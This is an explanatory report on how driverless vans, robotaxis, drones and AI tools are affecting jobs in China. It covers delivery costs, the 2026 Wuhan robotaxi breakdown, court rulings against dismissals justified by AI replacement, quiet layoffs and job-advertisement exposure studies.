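Qingdao, a port in the eastern province of Shandong, has one of China's largest robovan fleets. The city issued rules for low-speed driverless vehicles in March 2024 and opened 121 roads to tests that summer. Qingdao Zaobao (2024), a local newspaper, reported that the first 40 parcel vans started work on 1 August 2024. Neolix, the Beijing company that now makes most of the city's robovans, began a pilot there in June 2025 and later offered its vans through Didi's freight service. A customer orders a van in the Didi app, scans a code to open its door, loads the goods and sends the van off.

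Neolix had more than 1,200 vans in the city by December 2025 and still had around 1,200 in spring 2026, so the fleet had stopped growing. The company hopes to have 4,000 by the end of the year, according to *China wants more robots but not fewer workers* (2026). In April its chief executive, Yu Enyuan, gave a lower figure of 3,000 (Internet Info Agency, 2026), which would still mean adding about 1,800 vans in roughly eight months.

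*CES 2026:新石器无人车首秀* (Li Wenyao, 2026) reports that Neolix had deployed about 16,000 vehicles in total by January. Its fleet passed 27,000 in August, according to Internet Info Agency. A lack of vans therefore doesn't explain the pause. In Qingdao, the company has repeatedly changed the size of its fleet because the vans caused traffic jams. One April morning, groups of vans blocked the road near a large wholesale market while drivers honked and jeered.

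The vans may drive at any hour but deliver only in off-peak daytime hours. In 2025 they usually operated from about nine, after the morning rush, until about seven in the evening, according to Qingdao Zaobao (2025). This limits how much human work they can take over. For example, restaurants that want their meat before nine still need a person to drive it there.

Many of the people who used to do this work are in their 60s. They lift heavy loads, drive small three-wheeled vehicles that tip over easily, and earn little. Few young people want to take over from them. Wang Honglei, a Neolix executive, says the Qingdao authorities aren't worried about unemployment. Wang has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is plausible and fits the government's hope that machines will make up for an ageing workforce.

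Some workers could still lose income. A 63-year-old who carried vegetables for five restaurants loses that income if the restaurants switch to robovans. If he then stops looking for work, he isn't counted in the unemployment rate. Didi also offers driverless vans in its small and medium van classes, where they compete with the platform's human drivers. None of these accounts give those drivers' ages or earnings.

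### What a robovan saves

The most quoted cost figures come from a sorting hub in Tonglu, Zhejiang province, owned by the parcel company ZTO. Luo (2026), in *Logistics growth driven by smart systems*, reports that a robovan there uses about 15 yuan of electricity on a typical 60-kilometre run, while a conventional van would use at least 50 yuan of fuel. Luo also reports that each of the hub's eight robovans does the work of roughly three drivers.

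An electric van with a driver would also save about 35 yuan, so that saving doesn't come from removing the driver. The saving on wages is larger. The owner of a ZTO parcel station in Hangzhou told The Wire China that he used to rent a truck for about 3,000 yuan a month and pay a driver around 8,000. He then ordered a robovan for less than 20,000 yuan and expects it to pay for itself in two months.

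That sum leaves out the monthly fee manufacturers charge for the driving software and support. Qingdao Zaobao reports fees of 1,800 to about 4,000 yuan, depending on the model, for vans made by Zelos, his supplier. With the fee included, he would still recover the price in two to three months. This is the clearest case of a machine replacing a driver, though The Wire China doesn't report what happened to the driver.

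In another example, the saving depends on how steadily the van is used. A producer of bottled water near Qingdao pays outside drivers 1.8 yuan per large bottle for a 25-kilometre trip. The drivers don't load or unload, so a robovan could do their whole job. He calculated that a large Zelos van carrying 80 bottles twice a day would cost less than 1 yuan a bottle. The purchase price and fee come to about 4,480 yuan a month over the three-year contract. If the van runs every day, that is 0.93 yuan a bottle, or about 1.1 yuan with electricity at the Tonglu rate. The latter figure rises to about 1.2 yuan if the van runs 26 days a month. He would save at least 30% either way, but he was only considering the purchase, so his drivers still had their contract.

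Some robovan delivery prices may be too low to last. In Qingdao, a delivery of up to 30 kilometres costs 9.9 yuan. At the Tonglu rates, a conventional van would use 25 yuan of fuel over that distance, so no driver could match the price. But a robovan that returned empty would also lose money, because the 60-kilometre round trip would use 15 yuan of electricity. Short trips and shared loads make the business more realistic. In September 2025, 432 vans in Shenzhen earned 8.7 million yuan from 1.02 million deliveries, according to China Daily's *Driverless delivery cars transform courier sector* (2026). Each van made almost 80 deliveries a day, at about 8.5 yuan each.

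Manufacturers are also fighting a price war. David Yufei Chang, who runs the robovan company Whale Dynamic, told The Wire China that the industry's profits "aren't there". If investors are subsidizing prices, some drivers are losing work to robovans that will later become more expensive.

### How many drivers the vans could have replaced

About 33,000 short-range driverless delivery vehicles were on Chinese roads at the end of 2025. If each did the work of three drivers, they could have replaced 99,000 people. That would be equivalent to 0.45% of the around 22 million technology platform workers who carry passengers, parcels and meals.

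The multiplier of three is probably too high for the whole country. It is based on vans working around the clock, as they can in Tonglu, but vans in Qingdao work about ten hours a day. The manager of an SF Express parcel outlet near Qingdao told Qingdao Zaobao that one van does as much work as one young worker. Neolix's figures also suggest light use. Its 27,000 vans covered just over a million kilometres a day in August 2026, about 37 kilometres each, which is less than one Tonglu run.

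| Vans in use | Drivers replaced by each van | Work replaced | Compared with 22 million platform workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33,000 (end of 2025) | 1 | 33,000 | 0.15% |
| 33,000 (end of 2025) | 3 | 99,000 | 0.45% |
| 56,000 (rough estimate, August 2026) | 3 | 168,000 | 0.76% |
| 150,000 (Neolix's later goal for its own fleet) | 3 | 450,000 | 2.0% |

The August estimate assumes that Neolix kept its share of roughly half from the start of the year. All four rows also assume that every van took over a person's work, but some did not. In Xinjiang, robovans take two or three parcels at a time to villages 60 kilometres away, trips that seldom earned enough to justify sending a driver.

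The comparison also mixes two groups. Most of the 22 million serve passengers and consumers directly, while robovans mainly replace drivers who work for depots, shops and wholesalers. Most of the 99,000 would therefore not be platform workers, so the percentages overstate the loss among couriers.

Driving jobs on fixed goods routes have been disappearing, but probably only tens of thousands of them. The figures don't separate dismissals from vacancies that employers never filled. Unfilled vacancies may well account for more of the losses, since many of the drivers were near retirement.

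### Wuhan's robotaxis

Taxi drivers have more to lose. In Wuhan, they protested in 2024 as Baidu expanded its driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, which has a fleet of around 1,000 cars in the city. Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) described their worry about earnings. City officials responded by telling Baidu to stop publicising its robotaxi figures, and in late 2024 regulators stopped approving new robotaxis for several months to calm the public, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

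On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street in Wuhan. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck in fast-moving traffic. One passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly and called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to ifeng Tech's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Police reported no injuries and said a system fault was the likely cause. Baidu suspended the service across the city.

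In April three government agencies called in officials from the cities with robotaxis, and regulators stopped issuing licences. Companies could no longer add cars, start tests or move into new cities, although some, such as Pony AI, kept their existing services running. Safety concerns led to this freeze, unlike the earlier one, which was about jobs.

The halt lasted about three months. Regulators finished reviewing the industry in late June and gradually began issuing licences again, with one of the first going to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Wuhan residents saw Baidu's cars on the road from early July, some with a safety driver inside. By 3 August, customers could order them in three districts.

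The restart was only partial. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), published on 5 September, reported that users in one outer district completed trips, while others in Caidian, another outer district, waited a long time without getting a car. Baidu had still not explained the fault, but it had added network failures, hacking and power cuts to the risks that passengers accept when they order a ride. A draft of the road traffic law, which legislators first discussed on 25 August, would make manufacturers responsible for their cars' traffic offences in self-driving mode.

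Elsewhere Baidu has kept expanding. By October its service had a presence in 30 cities in China and abroad, and fully driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170% from the second quarter to the third. In *百度Q3财报*, an account of the company's results, Yang Liang (2026) lists progress in Shenzhen, Dubai, London and Hong Kong but doesn't mention Wuhan.

Before the breakdown, Baidu's Wuhan cars averaged up to 20 rides a day each. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 would provide at most 20,000 rides a day, about as many as 1,000 human drivers completing 20 each. That is enough to hurt drivers who wait for customers in the same districts, but it doesn't show that anyone had to give up driving. The four months without robotaxis offer an unusual chance to check whether they reduced drivers' income. If human drivers' daily fares rose in April and fell again in the reopened districts in August, while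 fares elsewhere in Wuhan stayed level, the robotaxis had been taking a measurable share.

The threat to drivers is forecast to grow. China was expected to have 14,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026. Goldman Sachs expects more than 700,000 within five years, or 12% of all ride-hailing vehicles. Each could replace more than one driver, because it can work day and night. Licences have been suspended twice in two years, which is a good reason to doubt that robotaxi numbers will grow this quickly, but less reason to doubt that they will grow.

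### Who decides how fast the machines spread

Driverless vehicles need official permission to use public roads, whereas a company can give its programmers a coding agent without any official's approval. He Jianfang, a product manager for robovans at the online retailer JD.com, told Luo that the technical problems can be solved and that the bigger challenge is "who gets the right to operate, and where".

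Local governments' plans for driverless delivery vehicles vary widely. Chen Xiaochuan (2026) reports in the newspaper Qingdao Wanbao that Shandong province wants more than 5,000 of them by the end of 2026, and senior officials there have talked of up to 15,000 by the end of 2027. In Shanghai, only part of the Lingang area was open to driverless goods vans in July 2026. The government of Putuo, a central district, admitted in *对市政协十四届四次会议第1121号提案的答复* (2026) that projects elsewhere in the city were lagging, and promised to proceed one pilot at a time.

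The state therefore has more influence over drivers' jobs than over programmers' or translators'. The AI Plus initiative itself contributed less to the spread of robovans, which was under way before it began. Beijing gave Neolix its first permit in 2021, and Qingdao wrote its rules in 2024. Some 15,000 robovans were in use by July 2025, a month before the State Council issued Document No. 11. Their price had fallen from over a million yuan a few years earlier to under 20,000, mainly because sensors and other parts had become cheaper.

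The fleet then more than doubled by the end of 2025. The campaign may have helped, since the Ministry of Commerce and other departments encouraged robovans in September, and the state-owned China Post announced that month that it would lease 7,000. But parcel companies also had strong commercial reasons to buy them. Shandong set its target in January 2026, after Neolix had put its first 1,200 vans on Qingdao's roads. The local fleet didn't grow in the following months, and traffic and delivery hours affected its size more than the target did.

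### Meituan's drones and its 200 trainees

Drones avoid traffic, but they carry only about one in 50,000 of China's parcels. More than 450 drones transport close to four million parcels a year, according to official data in Luo's article. China handles nearly 200 billion parcels a year in total.

Meituan believes it could use drones for 10% of China's instant food deliveries. There were 60 billion of these in 2025, so drones would have to make six billion trips a year. The parcel drones each average about 24 trips a day. At that rate, Meituan would need around 675,000 drones, or 135,000 if each flew five times as often. The company has not said when it expects to reach 10%.

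JD.com's plans have been less steady. It set up a self-driving department around 2015 but soon sidelined it, and the main engineers left. JD later turned to outside suppliers. In 2025 it started running robovans in parts of Shenzhen and hired a well-known engineer from a self-driving start-up. The vans help move parcels, but JD's couriers still deliver the parcels to the door.

To reassure couriers, Meituan trains some of them in Shanghai to load food onto drones or monitor flights from a command centre. The team has only 200 people. Mao Yinian of Meituan says the team will grow and that the company now also trains outsiders, such as staff at hospitals where drones carry test samples.

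The programme is tiny compared with Meituan's own ambition. If a courier makes 40 deliveries a day on 300 days a year, or 12,000 in all, six billion drone deliveries would replace the work of 500,000 couriers. The 200 trainees are 0.04% of that number. Drones have replaced hardly any couriers yet, so the team doesn't have to be that large today. But it can't grow in step with the losses, because drones save money only if they need far fewer people than they replace.

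Robovans will surely create some jobs in operations, maintenance and dispatch, as Li Tiegang, an economist at Shandong University, expects. But Neolix is already automating dispatch. In Beijing and Qingdao, an operator can tell its AI agent by phone to open the doors of 50 vans or send all those with low batteries to charge. The passengers in Wuhan who couldn't reach anyone needed more staff for only one evening.

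### Do the vans free couriers or replace them?

Neolix argues that its vans won't replace parcel couriers. Yu says a courier works about ten hours a day, spending four on transport and six going up and down stairs to deliver and collect parcels. The van takes over the transport, so the courier can concentrate on customers.

Some couriers do benefit. Zhang Fan, who serves over 2,000 households in Shenzhen, used to travel nearly six kilometres each way, four times a day, to fetch parcels. A van now brings them to within a few hundred metres, which Zhang says leaves more time for deliveries and for talking to customers. At the SF Express outlet near Qingdao, one van makes four return trips a day to a village 15 kilometres away, which saves the courier 15 minutes per trip, or an hour a day, much less than the four hours Yu saves.

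Employers decide how to use the saved time. If a courier spends all ten hours delivering instead of six, he can handle two-thirds more parcels, so six couriers could do the work of ten if the number of parcels stayed constant. China expects about 214 billion parcels in 2026, some 8% more than in 2025. At that pace, volume would take between six and seven years to grow by two-thirds. A company that switched all its routes to vans within two years would therefore need fewer couriers for some time, though it could reduce their number by not replacing those who leave. If each courier saved one hour instead of four, the same growth in parcels would offset the saving in about two years.

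A courier paid per parcel who delivers two-thirds more parcels earns two-thirds more if the rate stays the same, but nothing extra if the company cuts the rate by 40%. Translators faced the same problem when agencies lowered their rates for correcting machine drafts.

Yu's argument also assumes that people will keep doing the last stretch of each delivery, but Neolix is trying to automate it. In January 2026 the company presented the X1, a small robot designed to drive along pavements, enter office lobbies and take lifts. In August Yu described a future network of 10 million vehicles and 100 million robots that would load, unload and put goods on shelves. These robots have not replaced door-to-door couriers on any scale.

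### Why couriers earn so little

Couriers' income was under pressure before robovans became common. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Princeton University, told The Wire China that competition between delivery companies had already squeezed wages and made targets harder to meet. The large parcel companies charge very low prices to win more parcels, and several reported lower profit margins in the first half of 2025. Many white-collar workers who had lost their jobs in the slowing economy also moved into manual work, including deliveries. Chang says that labour "isn't scarce" and that a single short delivery costs less than 1 yuan.

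More couriers can lower each courier's income even if the pay per order stays the same. Suppose 25 couriers in one district share 1,000 orders a day at 5 yuan each, so each delivers 40 orders and earns 200 yuan. If five more people join, each delivers about 33 orders and earns 167 yuan, a drop of 17%. If machines instead take 0.5% of the orders, roughly the share in the earlier estimate for robovans, the original 25 each earn 199 yuan. Machines would have to take one order in six to lower income as much as the five new couriers do.

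The example illustrates how much more the number of couriers matters for pay than robovans do at today's level of automation, but it doesn't measure the difference. Measuring it would take several years of data on couriers' hourly earnings, from cities with many robovans and cities with few. Until such data exist, competition for the work and the price war explain low pay better than robots do. The number of parcels has also more than doubled in five years, so couriers aren't short of deliveries.

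AI may still be hurting couriers indirectly. Programmers and designers who lose their jobs to software and become couriers add to the competition for work, though there is no count of how many have done so. Low pay also protects couriers from being replaced by driverless vehicles. Chang says that where a short delivery costs less than 1 yuan, a driverless vehicle can hardly undercut a person on a round with many stops. It has a better chance in Japan and Hong Kong, where couriers cost far more.

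## Dismissal law and how firms cut jobs without dismissals

Most couriers have no employment contract, so dismissal law does little for them. Zhou, a quality supervisor at a technology company in Hangzhou, had one. He joined in November 2022 at 25,000 yuan a month to check large language models' answers to users and filter out anything illegal or private. His corrections helped improve the model, according to Zhejiang Daily's *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”* (2026). About two years later, the company decided that AI could do the checking by itself. It offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month and dismissed him in January 2025 after he refused.

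Chinese workers have to go to arbitration before they can sue, as Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) explains. Zhou won the arbitration. The company took the case to a district court in August 2025 and lost, then appealed and lost again. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the case on 28 April 2026, 15 months after the dismissal.

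### Why Zhou's employer lost

The company relied on a clause in China's Labor Contract Law about a "major change in objective circumstances", but it met none of the clause's conditions. An employer can use the clause only if such a change has made it impossible to carry out the contract, and if the two sides have tried and failed to agree on a new one.

The court used "major change" to mean events such as a relocation or a merger, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*. Zhou's employer dismissed him because AI was cheaper, and the court didn't accept a cost advantage as a change in objective circumstances, Deutsche Welle's *AI代替人类员工?中国法院裁定系违法裁员* (2026) reports. The employer had not closed a line of business or dismissed him to reduce losses.

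The company also hadn't shown that it could no longer carry out the contract. If it had dropped its AI products, Zhou would have had no answers to check. But the company still needed the answers checked and had found a cheaper way to do it.

The court considered the new post an unreasonable offer because it came with a 40% pay cut. According to CGTN (2026), the judges recommended that companies train people for more skilled work before considering moving them to another job at the same level. They also suggested compensating workers for extra costs, such as a longer commute.

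The court's reasoning leaves employers a way around the ruling. Pak (2026), in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, quotes the court as noting that the company's grounds did not include "business downsizing or operational difficulties". Many companies can cite those grounds in a slow economy. Zhou's employer said it ended his contract because of restructuring and reduced staffing needs. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, he learned only during arbitration that AI was behind the decision, though other accounts say the company mentioned AI from the start. The ruling gives employers good reason to leave AI out of dismissal letters, which will make AI's part in future job losses harder to trace.

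The reports give the amount the court ordered the company to pay, but not the total Zhou received. The company offered 311,695 yuan when it ended the contract, according to EHangzhou, which draws on the file the court released. The court ordered it to pay 261,695 yuan, according to Sina's *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026). It is hard to believe that Zhou fought for over a year and won 50,000 yuan less than he had turned down, because EHangzhou also reports that the arbitrators supported his claim for additional compensation. The gap of exactly 50,000 yuan suggests that both figures belong to one calculation. The company may, for instance, have owed 311,695 yuan in total and already paid 50,000. None of these reports explains the gap.

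The award is double the normal severance, Deutsche Welle reports. Normal severance is one month's pay per year of service, and half of the award is about 5.2 months of Zhou's pay. He had been at the company for little more than two years, so the court probably also counted earlier years of service. Zhejiang Daily reports that his previous employer, a finance firm, moved him to the company, its new subsidiary, in 2022. Under Chinese law, years of service carry over when an employer arranges such a move, unless it paid severance at the time.

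### The firm's choice and the firm's risk

Arbitrators in Beijing had already decided a similar case, which the city's labour bureau published on 26 December 2025. A man had collected map data by hand for a technology company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched entirely to automated collection with AI and closed his department. Late that year it dismissed him on the same ground Zhou's employer used. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful, and two courts upheld their decision, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

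Beijing's guidelines define a major change as one that neither side could foresee when they signed the contract. It must also make the main terms impossible to carry out, or so expensive that insisting on them would be plainly unfair. Beijing Daily's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025) lists examples such as natural disasters, and relocations and shutdowns caused by new laws or policies. The arbitrators argued that AI doesn't belong on this list because the company chose to adopt it to compete, and a company that changes its technology can expect some jobs to become redundant. They considered this a normal business risk, which the company had passed on to the map data collector by dismissing him.

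The point about foresight is the weaker part of this argument, because hardly anyone in 2009 could have foreseen that AI would collect map data 15 years later. The point about choice is stronger, but competition can leave a company with few options. If every rival maps a city at a tenth of the cost, a company that still sends people out to record the data by hand may not survive.

A Guangzhou judge, Chen Shiyuan, has left room for that objection. Her court ruled for Wei, a graphic designer whose employer had cancelled his post after bringing in an AI drawing system. But Southern Metropolis Daily's *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！* (2026) reports that Chen wrote that courts can't treat all such cases alike and must ask whether AI's takeover of a particular job in a particular industry was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control. Wei's employer failed that test because it still needed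 designers. It had created a broader design post, which Wei said he would have taken.

A private company would probably fail if it argued that the government's campaign forced it to adopt AI. The Beijing guidelines count some policy changes as grounds for dismissal, but Document No. 11 only encourages private companies to use AI. A state-owned company instructed to install a system would have a better case.

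The campaign can't have caused the Hangzhou or Beijing dismissals, because both happened before August 2025. Zhejiang Daily reports that a Shanghai court heard a similar dispute as early as 2017. In that case, a data analyst with 13 years' service lost his job to a system that, according to his employer, did eight hours of his work in ten minutes.

### What it costs to end a contract

The Labor Contract Law gives employers several ways to end a contract, in addition to dismissal for misconduct, illness or poor work. The table applies them to a hypothetical designer who earns 10,000 yuan a month and has worked for the company for four years and three months. Severance is one month's pay for each full year worked. A remaining period of six months or more counts as a full year, and anything shorter counts as half a year, so the designer gets 4.5 months' pay.

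| How the contract ends | What the employer needs | What the designer gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement that the employer proposes (Article 36) | The designer's signature | 45,000 yuan |
| Major change in objective circumstances (Article 40) | A contract that neither side can carry out, failed talks on a new one, and 30 days' notice or a month's pay | 45,000 yuan, or 55,000 without notice |
| Mass layoff (Article 41) | A ground on the law's list, talks with staff and a report to the authorities | 45,000 yuan |
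| Unlawful dismissal (Articles 48 and 87) | – | 90,000 yuan, or the job back |

For people who earn more than three times the local average wage, the law caps the monthly pay used to calculate severance and counts no more than 12 years of service.

If the employer wrongly claims a major change and gives no notice, it ends up paying 90,000 yuan instead of 55,000. The difference of 35,000 yuan is similar to the amount the courts added in Wei's case. His employer had already paid him about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of notice, and the courts added just over 35,000.

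The penalty is small compared with the wages an employer saves. Dismissing the designer saves the company 10,000 yuan a month, so it recovers the 90,000 yuan in nine months, excluding the cost of the AI. For a designer with one year of service, it would take two months. For someone like the map data collector, who had over 15 years of service, it would take about 31 months if the cap didn't apply. Double compensation therefore gives long-serving employees some protection but gives recent graduates almost none.

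Zhou's case also took a long time, with the ruling published 15 months after his dismissal. His award equals about ten and a half months of his old salary, less than he would have earned over those 15 months. According to Zhejiang Daily, he is 35 and has a mortgage, a son in kindergarten and parents to support.

### Layoffs of 20 people or more

An employer that wants to cut at least 20 people, or at least 10% of its staff, has to follow the procedure for mass layoffs. It must explain the situation to the trade union or to all employees 30 days ahead, listen to their views, and report its plan to the local labour authorities. It should prioritise keeping people with long or open-ended contracts and sole earners who support children or elderly relatives. If it recruits again within six months, the people it laid off have priority.

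Reuters' June 2026 investigation, *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption*, reports that companies need government approval for cuts of more than 10%. The statute requires a report, not approval. The 10% figure is also misleading for large companies, because cutting 20 people is enough to trigger the requirement, and that is only 0.2% of the staff at a company with 10,000 employees. Fei's employer let about 160 people go, so it should have followed this procedure unless the employees signed agreements to leave.

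Companies may carry out mass layoffs because of "major technological innovation" if they still have to cut staff after trying to change their contracts. Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, argues that AI falls under this provision. In Workers' Daily's *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (2026), he notes that lawmakers put new technology under mass layoffs and not under the clause that Zhou's employer used, and concludes that they must have meant to keep the two provisions separate.

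Shen's reading fits the text of the law well, and it explains the courts' results without relying on what a company could foresee. Oddly, under it a company of 1,000 people may have a lawful way to replace 25 checkers with AI but would have none to replace Zhou alone, because the procedure starts at 20 people. The company would have to find Zhou another post or persuade him to leave.

Few companies have used this route for AI. Yu Yue, a Beijing lawyer, told Workers' Daily that the criteria are unclear, the procedure is demanding and the cost is high. An agreement with the employee is simpler. In late 2025 Baidu reportedly offered three months' pay plus one month for each year of service, which is more than double severance only for people with less than three years at the company. A programmer with 15 years would get 18 months' pay for signing. Winning in court could bring up to 30 months'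 pay, but signing avoids the risk and delay of a lawsuit.

### How much weight a published case carries

Chinese courts don't have to follow other courts' earlier decisions. The nearest thing to a binding precedent is a "guiding case", which only the Supreme People's Court can select and which judges are supposed to take into account. Zhou's case is not a guiding case. The Hangzhou court released it as a "typical" case, a label for cases that should serve as models for other courts, according to The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026). Beijing's labour bureau used the same label for the map data collector's case.

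The label probably matters most in Hangzhou, where district judges know that the intermediate court will hear any appeal and have little to gain from disagreeing with it. A judge in Chengdu may well be persuaded but is free to decide otherwise. Even where courts side with workers, arbitrators can first rule against them. In Guangzhou, Wei won only by going to court after arbitrators accepted the company's argument and rejected his claim for extra compensation, as China Youth Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026) reports.

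The rulings also help workers who never sue. Jiang Xiaotong, Zhou's lawyer, told The New York Times that people are now far more willing to defend their rights. Employees can cite the Hangzhou case in negotiations to ask for more, and personnel managers who have read it may raise their offers.

Guang Li, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing in Munich, considers Chinese law more protective of employees than German law in some respects. According to Deutsche Welle, a German employer can dismiss someone replaced by AI if the post is permanently gone, the business decision was reasonable and the company has no other work for the person. The decision to adopt AI can therefore justify a dismissal in Germany, whereas the company in Beijing lost its case because of that decision. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, doubts that these protections help workers much. In Michigan Public's *China's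 courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, he says the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

### Quiet cuts

Nine workers in technology, entertainment and advertising told Reuters how Chinese companies reduce staff without drawing the government's attention. Their accounts are detailed, but most of the workers are anonymous, and nine people are too few to show how common these methods are. A senior manager at a large financial technology company said private companies will have to put up with some inefficiency, because mass layoffs could cause social instability and have political consequences.

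Liu, 26, works in Hangzhou as a contractor for a large internet company. She told Reuters that the company began quietly letting contractors go in March 2026, after ordering staff to use AI tools. Reuters doesn't describe her contract, but contractors usually work for an outside agency or are self-employed, so the internet company can end their assignments without legally dismissing anyone. An agency may still owe severance, but it has a better defence than Zhou's employer had, because it didn't choose to adopt AI and has lost a client's order.

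This gap could widen. Li Qiang of Zhaopin predicts in Zhejiang Daily that companies may eventually keep full-time staff only for core and technical posts, about 40% of the total, and use flexible labour for much of the rest. If Li is right, the Zhou ruling would cover a minority of such a company's workers.

Liu's employer ordered staff to use tools including OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread very quickly in China in 2026. Staff write their workflows into it. For example, a marketing employee might write that every Monday she downloads the sales figures, removes returned orders, compares the rest with the previous week and sends her manager a summary with the three biggest changes. Once she has written this down precisely, including what to do when a figure is missing, the agent can produce the summary without her. Liu said that people who have written down all their workflows "can basically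 be fired".

Other employers collect their staff's knowledge in similar ways. An internet company in Beijing made employees feed their work experience into its internal AI, according to Workers' Daily's *AI工作“搭子”来了，劳动保护规则如何更新？* (2026). A games and media company in Shandong trained a digital double of a personnel clerk who had left. The double now answers enquiries, sends invitations and makes spreadsheets.

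An employee who has to write down her workflows has no grounds to sue yet. If the company then dismisses her because the agent can do her job, she is in Zhou's position and has a good case. But the company can instead wait until her fixed-term contract expires. It then needs no reason to let her go and owes only ordinary severance. After two such contracts, a worker can usually insist on a permanent one, so the company has a reason to decide early whether to keep her.

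Liu's employer has also reduced graduate hiring. Shujing He, the Plenum analyst, told Reuters that AI is likely to reduce large companies' need to hire, but that they will be cautious about direct job cuts. If a company cuts its annual graduate intake from 200 to 100, a hundred jobs disappear, but the graduates it would have hired have no contract to enforce and can't be identified. A senior personnel manager at an internet company told Zhejiang Daily that employers prefer experienced staff who use AI, and that AI is gradually taking over the simple tasks from which beginners used to learn.

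Performance reviews put pressure on employees who stay. A data engineer at a large technology company told Reuters that his manager began ranking employees by token use in March and that the ranking will count towards reviews and promotions. Someone with a poor rating may lose a bonus or promotion and eventually resign. People who resign normally get no severance, so a resignation costs the company less than even a lawful dismissal.

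Courts can step in if the employer ends the contract. Workers' Daily reports that a restaurant company in Jiangsu province used an automated points system that started the dismissal of a waiter named Zhang after his score fell below zero. A court in Suzhou ruled that using software doesn't relieve the employer of its duty to check the facts and hear the employee, and awarded Zhang over 27,000 yuan. The same reasoning should protect an engineer whose company dismisses him for using too few tokens, but it would help him much less if he lost a promotion and left.

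Some companies cut jobs openly. Ayase, a 22-year-old producer of short dramas, told Reuters that she lost her job in February when her studio switched to AI. The Hangzhou ruling could help her if she had an employment contract. But she had only recently graduated, and with less than a year of service she would get at most two months' pay in double compensation, which is hardly worth a year or more of arbitration and appeals.

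The rulings may push job losses towards people like Liu and the graduates. If dismissing a permanent employee becomes more expensive and letting a contractor go does not, an employer who wants to save on wages will start with contractors. The campaign adds to this pressure because the government wants companies to adopt AI quickly but avoid visible layoffs. The rulings came too late to explain what Liu saw in March 2026, although the Beijing case had been public for over two months by then. Companies already had reasons to start with contractors and unfilled vacancies, which have always been the cheapest cuts.

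Court records won't show how many jobs firms cut without dismissals, since a graduate who is never hired, for example, has no dispute to bring. Hangzhou's courts handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, nearly 62% more than in 2024, according to Sixth Tone, which doesn't report how many involved AI. Wu Bowen, a judge in Beijing, told Workers' Daily that AI disputes are still a small share of labour cases but are growing noticeably. They involve programmers, designers, data-entry clerks, telephone agents, assembly workers and translators.

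## What nationwide job advertisements show about who was hit first

Job advertisements can show some of the hiring cuts that don't appear in court records, and several teams have compared millions of advertisements in China. Most of the teams start with an exposure index, which scores how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up.

### How an exposure index works

Researchers split an occupation into tasks, score each task from 0 to 1 and take the average. A task counts for more if advertisements mention it more often. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, gave greeting walk-in customers a score of 0.20 and data analysis 0.75. Suppose the advertisements for shop assistants mention greeting customers 80 times and data analysis 20 times. The occupation's score is then

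(80 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.75) ÷ 100 = 0.31.

An occupation with the two numbers reversed would score 0.64, which is about the actual score for Java programmers. Accountants score about 0.49 and food couriers 0.15.

Chen and colleagues gave high scores both to tasks that a language model can take over and to tasks that it only speeds up. A score of 0.64 therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 64% of a programmer's work. A tool that replaces programmers can produce the same score as one that only helps them work faster.

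High exposure to AI also doesn't always mean high use. *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (Li Lixing and Wang Anqi, 2026), a review of research on AI and inequality, cites usage data from the American company Anthropic. In those data, managers, architects and engineers use AI little in their work, despite their high theoretical exposure.

An occupation's average score can hide large differences between its jobs. In Chen and colleagues' data, advertisements for the lowest-paid production workers score about 0.17 and those for the best-paid about 0.48, because the better-paid jobs involve quality records and coordination. Java programmers' tasks hardly vary with experience, so the average describes their jobs well.

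### The Peking University index

Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, and her colleagues built an index from about 1.25 million advertisements posted on the recruitment platform Zhaopin from January 2018 to May 2024. They matched the duties in each advertisement to 2,087 work activities in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. An AI tool then scored how likely a language model was to replace each activity. Earlier researchers had usually given Chinese occupations the scores of American ones with the same title, which can mislead if a sales job in Chengdu involves different work from one in Chicago. Li and Wang report that the Chinese index correlates strongly but not perfectly with an American one.

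*Large language models affecting jobs* (Li, 2025) gave editing and translation a score of 0.89 in 2024, up 0.09 from 2022. The group covering human resources, administration, finance and law scored 0.68, up 0.04. Groups with higher scores had larger declines in job advertisements between 2022 and 2024.

Sales and business development lost the most among the occupations Li names. Its share of all advertisements was over five percentage points lower in the first half of 2024 than in 2022. Software and hardware development, operations, testing and the office group lost over one point. But measuring losses in percentage points makes large occupations look worse. If translators account for 0.5% of advertisements, they can lose at most half a point, even if every vacancy disappears. The housing slump may also have hurt sales staff more than chatbots did, and the university and Zhaopin themselves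 named industrial restructuring as another possible cause.

### The study of 750 million advertisements

Chen and colleagues collected 752.6 million advertisements posted on five recruitment platforms from January 2022 to June 2026. Removing duplicates left 116 million different job descriptions. A language model extracted tasks and requirements from a sample of 2.3 million descriptions, and the researchers merged phrases with the same meaning into a list of 44,479 tasks and 20,721 requirements. A second model scored the items on this list, and simple text-matching software then found them in the full set of descriptions.

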